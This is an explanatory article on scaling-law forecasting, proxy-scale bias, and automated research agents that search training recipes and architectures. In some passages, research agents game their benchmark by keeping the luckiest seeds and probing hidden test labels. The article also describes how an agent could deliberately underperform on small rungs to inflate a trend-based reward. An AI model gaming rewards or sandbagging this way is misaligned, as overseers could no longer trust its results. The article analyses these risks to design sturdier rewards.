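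The forecast came from a grid of smaller runs. At each of several compute budgets, the group trained models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that all used the same compute. One of Marin's models, for example, had 6.7 billion parameters but trained on only 7 billion tokens, far fewer than is optimal for its size. Plotting loss against model size at one budget gives a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is the best loss for that budget. The scaling law describes how this best loss falls as the budget grows. The group held out runs at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs to test the fit, and used several seeds.

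According to Marin, the forecast took 300 times less compute than the run it predicted. The largest budget in the fit seems to have been 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, about 1/300 of the target run's, so the figure probably describes how far the group extrapolated. The full grid would have used more compute, since it contains several runs at each budget.

An error of 0.2 percent is small even for a ladder. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, it is equivalent to a change of about 4 percent in compute. The best forecasts of Choshen and colleagues typically had errors about twenty times as large, but those researchers had to use models that other people had trained in different ways, whereas the Delphi group designed its whole recipe to scale smoothly.

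Much of that design concerns hyperparameters. Delphi's optimizer, AdamH, is a version of Adam that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix at its initial value. This makes weight decay unnecessary, so the group doesn't need a rule for scaling it. The learning rate follows a version of CompleteP and is also multiplied by (T_0/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T_0 is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, this factor alone cuts the learning rate to 0.19 of its base value. The exponent is close to the 0.32 that Bjorck and colleagues measured. An inverse-square-root rule would have cut the rate to 0.06 of its base value.

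Delphi also includes forecasts for MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, made in two steps as in Bhagia and colleagues' work. The group fitted the second step, an S-shaped curve that gives accuracy, to models from outside the suite. This lets the group forecast accuracy even though its own models score close to chance below about 10^21 FLOPs. But the forecasts assume that probability and accuracy are related in the same way in the outside models as in Marin's, which may not hold if the training data differs.

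The Delphi suite's success applies only to runs that aim for the lowest loss at a given compute. For its largest model, that meant about 25 tokens per parameter, while Beam trained on about 1,017 tokens per parameter. Marin has some measurements of the penalty for departing from the optimum, but its forecast doesn't test whether the same law would work for a heavily overtrained model.

A follow-up, *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, applies the approach to models that continue training on a mixture with more mathematics. It fits a separate curve for each data mixture and learning rate, using models from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, and compares the forecasts with runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs. The forecasts get worse when the largest budget is left out of the fit, and the fit fails as more of the top budgets are removed.

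### Why it matters when the forecast appears

A team that fits a curve after the target run has finished can still choose to leave out the smallest rung, include or omit the constant for irreducible loss, or count parameters differently. Each choice may be reasonable, but the team already knows which ones make the curve pass through the final result. In the invented three-rung example, omitting the constant changed the baseline's forecast by 2 percent, ten times the error of the Delphi forecast, so the choice of formula alone could make an inaccurate forecast look accurate.

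Publishing a forecast in advance removes this freedom and makes failures visible. If ten teams make forecasts privately and only the three that were right write about them, readers will think the method far more reliable than it is.

The large run must also follow the recipe behind the forecast. Marin changed the recipe for an earlier 32-billion-parameter model during training as evidence came in. Marin reports that most of the recipe from its 8-billion-parameter model transferred, but the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps and the team had to intervene. Intervening is a sensible way to rescue a model, but the run would no longer have been a clean test of a forecast for the original recipe.

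Marin later published a loss forecast in advance for a mixture-of-experts model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. At that compute, the model would have trained on about a trillion tokens. The website that republished Liang's post describes the outcome as better than the forecast but doesn't give the final loss. Even a loss lower than the forecast is a forecasting error, and how much the result supports the method depends on the size of that error.

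### What closed developers have disclosed

OpenAI made the best-known early forecast of this kind, for GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report describes fitting a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI said it made the forecast shortly after the run started, without any partial results. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of the HumanEval programming problems.

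These forecasts extrapolated further than Delphi's, but they are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI published the forecasts and the results together, so the claim that the forecasts came first is self-reported. It also did not disclose the model's size or training compute.

Meta has described using small models to compare two recipes rather than to forecast one loss. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt its architecture, optimization and data curation over nine months. It fitted a scaling law to a series of small models trained with the new recipe and calculated how much compute the recipe needs to reach a given level of performance. According to Meta, Muse Spark's recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute needed by the recipe for its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick. This result is also self-reported, and the post doesn't give the sizes of the small models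 or the error of the fit.

The size of such a gain depends heavily on what the new recipe is compared with. Magic puts Muse Spark's gain over Kimi K2, another company's open model, at only 3.3 times. The gain also depends on the text used to measure the loss. The table gives Magic's estimates of how many times more compute three open models used than its own recipe would need to match them.

| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
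|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

Magic's gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro is 20 times on mathematics papers and 120 times on computer science papers, so a company that reported only one of these results could honestly claim either figure. Magic designs its data for coding and AI research and uses its own private test sets, so the estimates probably overstate its recipe's advantage in general use. Microsoft AI limits this freedom to choose among results by fixing the weights of its combined score in advance: 50 percent for code, 17.5 percent for mathematics, 17.5 percent for other science and engineering, 10 percent for general knowledge and 5 percent for languages other than English.

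Meta also calls Muse Spark the first step on its scaling ladder, but it uses the phrase more loosely. Fortune (2026) describes each generation of models as validating the one before. The rungs in this sense are finished products that may differ in much more than size. Such a family can show that a company's software and general approach work at larger sizes, but it can't isolate the effect of one change. In the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), for example, the two smaller models trained on 10 trillion tokens each, while the largest trained on 17 trillion and used a new method for balancing its experts.

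Researchers have sometimes been franker about failures in interviews than companies are in reports. Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that trends from small models had held well for some changes but not others, and that changes that help at small scale can hurt at large scale. Researchers therefore had to rely partly on intuition about which trends to trust. Douglas was recalling general experience and cited no specific experiments or measurements, but his account agrees with what Magic reports.

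### Predicting one recipe's loss and choosing between two

None of the successful forecasts shows that the developer chose the best recipe, because a forecast can be exactly right for a recipe that is worse than one the team rejected. Choosing between recipes also requires more accurate forecasts than predicting the result of one. If the forecasts for two recipes are each off by 0.2 percent in opposite directions, the difference between them is off by 0.4 percent, which is equivalent to about 8 percent of the compute. The developer could still recognize a gain of 50 percent, but not one of 5 percent unless the two forecasts share most of their errors, so that they cancel.

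A developer can check a choice directly only by training both recipes at full size, which a ladder is meant to avoid. Microsoft AI did this with two data mixtures while working on an earlier generation of models, and found that the small-model results had pointed to the wrong one for science and engineering.

Microsoft AI compared two data mixtures, one that was about half code and another with much more scientific and technical text. Models with about 5 billion active parameters had a lower loss on held-out technical text when they trained on the technical mixture. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, changing only the proportions of the sources. The technical mixture again gave the lower loss on technical text early in training, but the curves crossed about halfway through, and the code-heavy mixture finished with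 the lower loss.

The company suspects two sources of good technical text that contained many near-duplicates and covered a narrow range of material. These sources made up 11.8 percent of the technical mixture, or about 2.4 trillion tokens in the large run, and 0.3 percent of the other mixture. Near-duplicates act much like repeated passes over the same text, so a large model on a long run would gain less from them than a small one. This explanation fits the other evidence on repetition, but it remains a hypothesis because the company doesn't report a run without those sources.

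The reversal led Microsoft AI to change how it chose the data for MAI-Thinking-1. It divided its sources into about ten categories and alternately adjusted the proportions within and between them, repeating no dataset more than eight times. It then trained a few of the most promising mixtures with about 2.8 times as much compute, and the best mixture at the smaller scale was still the best. This is reassuring, but the test covered only a small increase in compute. If the models in the earlier comparison all had the same number of tokens per parameter, going from 5 to 23 billion active parameters took about 21 times as much compute. A test with only 2.8 times as much could easily have missed that reversal.

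One documented reversal doesn't show how common reversals are. In their reports, Microsoft AI, Reflection AI, Meta and Magic don't disclose how many changes they tested, how many they accepted, or how many of the accepted changes stopped helping at full size. They disclose even less about rejected changes that might have worked. Readers can't infer these numbers from a successful final run, because the gains from good changes can hide the losses from bad ones.

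A developer could estimate the failure rate without repeating the whole process. It could pick a few accepted changes at random, remove each one separately from the finished recipe, and train the result at a tenth of full scale. Magic already trains its accumulated recipes at that scale. Ten such runs would take about as much compute as the large run, which may explain why no developer has published such a test.

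## Ladders when AI systems choose the experiments

Language-model agents can now propose a change to a training recipe, write the code, run the experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. A human team might test a hundred changes on small models, while an agent can test thousands. This makes proxy-scale bias worse, because a search keeps whatever does best in the small runs, and the more changes it tries, the more likely it is to find one that suits only small models.

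### The best of a thousand changes

Suppose each change's gain in compute efficiency in a small run is the sum of two independent parts, one that lasts at every size and one that is specific to the small model and disappears in the target run. Across the changes an agent proposes, both parts average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 percent for the lasting part and 4 percent for the other. The small-run gains therefore have a standard deviation of 5 percent. The agent measures these gains without error and keeps the change with the largest one.

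| Changes tried | Winner's gain in the small run | Part that lasts | Part that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% | 5.8% | 10.4% |

The wider search still finds a better change, but it overstates the gain by more. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* gives the general condition for a reversal. The ranking of two settings reverses when the gap between them shifts, from the small model to the large one, by more than its size at the small model. More precise small runs would measure only the small-model gap, not how much it shifts.

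A wider search can even select a worse change if a few candidates have very large gains only at the small size. Suppose one change in 200 adds a further 20 percent in the small run and nothing in the target run. A search of 10 changes has a 5 percent chance of including at least one of these, and a search of 1,000 has a 99 percent chance. Going from 100 changes to 1,000 raises the winner's average gain in the small run from about 16 to 25 percent, but lowers the average gain that carries over to the target run from about 3 to 2 percent.

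A *judge* is a model that scores ideas before anyone tests them. If its training labels come from small runs, it learns the same preference. In the original version of the example, a judge that predicted every small run perfectly would pick the change with the larger lasting effect in only 70 percent of pairs, and more small-run labels would not raise that figure. If the judge also decides which experiments to run, the search produces little evidence that could correct the judge.

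### What survived at larger sizes

Four projects ran an automated search on small models and then tested what it found on a larger one. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, which searches for designs whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with its square as in a standard Transformer. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, which looks for new language-model designs of any kind. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training script of a small language model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine Claude agents look for better ways to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one.

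| System | Search on small models | Larger test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 designs, 20 million parameters | About 150 designs, 340 million | 105 passed |
| ASI-Arch | | 5 designs, 1.3 billion | All 5 beat the baseline |
| Genesys | About 1,000 designs, 14 million | 5 designs, 350 million | 1 beat the best human design |
| Autoresearch | About 700 experiments, 12 layers | 20 changes together, 24 layers | 11% faster training |
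| Weak-to-strong agents | 800 agent-hours, 0.5 and 4 billion | 1 method, Claude Sonnet 4 | No gain beyond noise |

ASI-Arch has the highest survival rate. Of its 1,773 candidates, 1,350 beat the baseline, a human-designed model called DeltaNet, at 20 million parameters. Xu and colleagues chose some of these to retrain at 340 million parameters, and about 70 percent beat DeltaNet again. They retrained none of the designs that had failed at 20 million, so the experiment can't show how many good designs the search discarded. The small models trained on 50 tokens per parameter and the larger ones on only 3, so the larger test measured little more than early training progress.

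Each of the five finalists trained on 15 billion tokens, using nearly 1,000 times the compute of a search run. Their average scores on 14 tests were 0.07 to 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet's, and four of the five also beat Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The average gain was 0.77 points on the tests the search had used and 0.29 on six new ones. Xu and colleagues take the gain on the new tests as evidence against overfitting. It is some evidence, but selecting designs on the first set of tests would also produce a drop of more than half. The finalists processed 18 to 32 percent fewer training tokens per second than DeltaNet, so a comparison at equal training time would have been less favourable to them.

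Such a search can also compound its early choices. ASI-Arch makes each new design by modifying one of the ten highest-scoring designs so far. Two thirds of each score comes from the loss and test results of a 20-million-parameter model, and the rest is a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and efficiency. The larger models are used to check the results, but they don't influence what the system proposes next. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same architecture search and extends the approach to training data and training algorithms.

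Genesys builds a ladder into its search. Its "Ladder of Scales" allows 1,000 designs at 14 million parameters, each trained on 0.7 billion tokens, and fewer at each larger size, down to 5 designs at 350 million parameters and 50 billion tokens. The system can train a design at a larger size only after it has trained enough designs at the size below. The agents produced 1,162 designs, and 1,062 of them completed pretraining and evaluation.

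After a thousand attempts, the search had matched the human designs that seeded it but not clearly beaten them. Cheng and colleagues compared its five best designs with the five human ones. At 350 million parameters, the new designs had the top score on six of nine tests, but those six wins were spread across all five designs. Only one new design had a higher average than the best human design, 61.81 percent against 61.78. At 125 million parameters, again only one did, 58.39 percent against 58.37, and it was a different design. One of the nine tests has just 71 questions, so one more correct answer there would raise the average by 0.16 points, far more than either lead.

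Tuning could have affected the outcome in either direction. Genesys used one learning rate for all new designs of a given size, which favours designs that suit that rate. The human designs used their developers' published settings.

Autoresearch is closer to everyday tuning. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, the agent worked on a 12-layer model, and the gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer one. Together, the changes cut the larger model's training time by 11 percent. They were tested as a group and over a small increase in size, so the result doesn't show how many of the 20 still helped.

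Some of the changes autoresearch finds look specific to short runs. The public version trains for five minutes per experiment, according to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide*. Garry's List reproduces the log of another search, with 83 experiments and 15 accepted changes. One accepted change halved the batch from 524,000 to 262,000 tokens to fit in more updates. Extra updates help more in a five-minute run than in one lasting several weeks, which already has plenty. The agent also raised two learning rates, but the best learning rate falls as runs get longer.

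The weak-to-strong agents made the largest gain on small models but no measurable gain on a large one. Their score was the share of a performance gap they recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost Anthropic puts at about $18,000.

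The team then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, within the noise. This method had scored 0.78 on the small models, not 0.97, although The Decoder describes it as the agents' best. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they got too weak a signal from the larger model, because they asked it only for one-word choices between two answers. The data and the training system had changed along with the model, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of size.

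They also point out the opposite risk. Ideas that relied on reinforcement learning, or on examples placed in the model's prompt, mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. An agent that learned from these experiments would conclude that neither approach worked. The agents already tended to narrow their search. When the team did not assign each agent a starting direction, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, and their final score was lower.

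Two other studies applied an automated system's results in a new setting, with mixed success. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote the code that runs a language model as a research agent and tested each version with an inexpensive model, Gemini 3 Flash. The final version also helped two stronger models, but the gains were smaller on a benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks. On that benchmark, the strongest model, Fable 5, scored within one standard error of its result with the original code.

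*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and then one with 22 million on a harder dataset. Training on blends of two images lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points and raised the larger one's by 0.77. The paper attributes the reversal to the new dataset's 100 classes, so model size may have little to do with it. More importantly for automated research, the agent carried its old settings over without comment and rechecked them only after a human told it to. The paper recommends storing each finding with the conditions under which the agent confirmed it, and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change.

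### Models that predict research results

Testing a thousand ideas takes a lot of compute even on small models, so researchers have trained language models to predict which ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods from conference papers and labeled each pair with the method that won on most of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's training data ended.

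The judge picked the winner in 77 percent of the test pairs, while models without this fine-tuning did no better than chance. On 45 pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4 percent, compared with 48.9 percent for majority votes by groups of five experts. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, it was right in 21, or 63.6 percent. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so this result is only suggestive. The unpublished ideas were also all ways of prompting a model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge would compare ways of training one.

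The paper doesn't report the sizes of the models behind its labels or test whether the judge's accuracy holds for larger experiments. Each label reflects whatever scale the original researchers had the compute to run. The team checked that the judge was not simply preferring newer ideas, longer descriptions or famous laboratories, but those checks would not detect a preference for methods that suit small experiments. Such a preference would raise the judge's test accuracy, because the test labels come from the same kind of experiment as the training labels.

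Wen, Si and colleagues paired methods only within a paper, which avoids comparing results from different set-ups but keeps any unfairness in the paper's own comparison. If the baseline was undertuned, the label still counts as a win for the new method, and the judge learns from it.

A successor, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), takes its labels from public leaderboards. Small fine-tuned models predicted these labels as well as or better than much larger general ones. Both papers suggest using their judges as reward models, which would train idea-generating systems to produce ideas the judges score highly. The 2026 paper says its experiments don't yet measure how well this would work.

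Agents can also learn such preferences without a separate judge. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trained research agents on automatically generated machine-learning tasks, then gave them the script of a small language model to tune. The agents consistently proposed better hyperparameters on their first attempt. They had evidently learned something about which settings work in small experiments. That knowledge is useful for tuning small models, but relying on it to choose settings for large ones is risky.

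Testing whether a judge's accuracy holds at scale would take little compute. Researchers could train a judge on comparisons between small models and test it on pairs whose ranking at a larger size is known, such as pairs drawn from the 25 corpora that Magnusson and colleagues used at 14 model sizes. They should report accuracy separately for pairs that change order, because if a tenth of pairs reverse, a judge that perfectly predicts the small runs would score 90 percent overall and get every reversal wrong. An untrained judge is also worth testing. In Genesys, a language model reviewed each proposal before the system built it, and its ratings barely correlated with the results among the designs that were trained.

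### Putting a ladder into the reward

An automated search maximizes a *reward*, the number it uses to decide which changes to keep. The agents may also train on that number. A team can build a ladder into the reward by rewarding compute efficiency on the top rung, rewarding the trend across rungs, or testing every change on the smallest rung and promoting only the best to larger runs.

The table compares them on the three-rung example, with rungs at C = 1, 10 and 100, a target at C = 1,000 and a random error of 0.005 nats in each loss. The last column shows the gain that the luckiest of the 1,000 changes would seem to have if none of them had any effect.

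| Reward | Compute for 1,000 changes, in target runs | Error in one forecast | Apparent gain of the best useless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at C = 1 | 1 | 4% | 13% |
| Efficiency at C = 100 | 100 | 6% | 22% |
| Trend across three rungs | 111 | 9% | 32% |
| One run at C = 1, then the best ten at C = 100 | 2 | 6% | 10% |

Measuring **efficiency on the top rung** excludes gains specific to the smallest models, but not gains that disappear between C = 100 and the target. Testing every change there takes far too much compute for a broad search. An agent could also exploit the noise. The weak-to-strong agents did this on their own benchmark by training with many random seeds, keeping the luckiest model and using it to train the next one. They also recovered some hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Limiting submissions stopped these exploits only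 when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. To make cheating harder, a team can have a separate program choose the seeds, rerun the winner and score it on data the agents have never queried.

None of the systems described here rewards efficiency on the top rung alone. Genesys comes closest, because it scores a design by its average performance over several model sizes and uses that score to choose which designs to modify next, so results from larger models influence what it proposes. But the average doesn't show whether a design's gains grow or shrink with model size. A design with gains of 4, 2 and 0 points on three successive rungs gets the same score as one with gains of 0, 2 and 4, although the second is the better choice for a large run.

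**The trend across rungs** would distinguish those two designs, but using it as a reward for automated search is still only a proposal, and it has serious drawbacks. It takes slightly more compute than the top rung alone, and it has the largest random error, which a search over many changes magnifies.

It also gives an agent a reason to do badly on the smallest rung on purpose. That rung has a leverage of −2/3 in the forecast, so making its model 10 percent less efficient raises the forecast for the target by about 7 percent. The agent could do this just by choosing a poor learning rate. A team can prevent this by having a separate program tune every rung, but a design's code could still check the network's width and switch off a useful component in narrow networks. Requiring every change to beat the baseline on the smallest rung would stop both tricks, but it would also exclude methods that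 start behind the baseline and overtake it at larger scales, which the trend is meant to find.

**Promotion** takes the least compute of the three and is the only one that automated systems have used widely. ASI-Arch and Genesys both promote designs in stages, much as human teams do. In the example of lasting and size-specific gains, retesting the ten best of 1,000 changes in larger runs would raise the winner's lasting gain from 5.8 to about 8.6 percent, if the larger runs measured the lasting part exactly. With a random error of 6 percent in each retest, it would rise only to about 6.2 percent. Running each of the ten with four seeds would raise it to about 7.2 percent, but the 40 runs would together take as much compute as four target runs.

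Under promotion, a method that does poorly on the smallest rung never reaches a larger one, so the search would discard a slow starter like method B in the first invented example. Genesys reduces this risk by spending a small share of its tests on designs with low scores. An agent could also fill all ten places with variations on one trick that works only in small models. ASI-Arch would make this harder because it compares each proposal with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects superficial variants.

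A team could also use the results of the promoted runs to correct the reward, by estimating how much of a small-run gain usually lasts. In the example, 36 percent of it does. Results from ten randomly chosen changes would estimate this share with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Results from the top ten changes would give a standard error of about 49 points, because their small-run gains are so similar. Promoting a few changes at random therefore improves the estimate and also gives a chance to changes that start slowly.

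Multiplying every gain by 0.36 leaves the ranking unchanged. A correction changes decisions only if it differs between kinds of change, for example if gains from new batch sizes tend to disappear and gains from new layer designs tend to last. Learning these differences requires labels for each kind of change, and the judge must be given the model size and token horizon for every result it trains on. ASI-Arch and Genesys promote designs to larger models, but neither uses the results to train a judge in this way.
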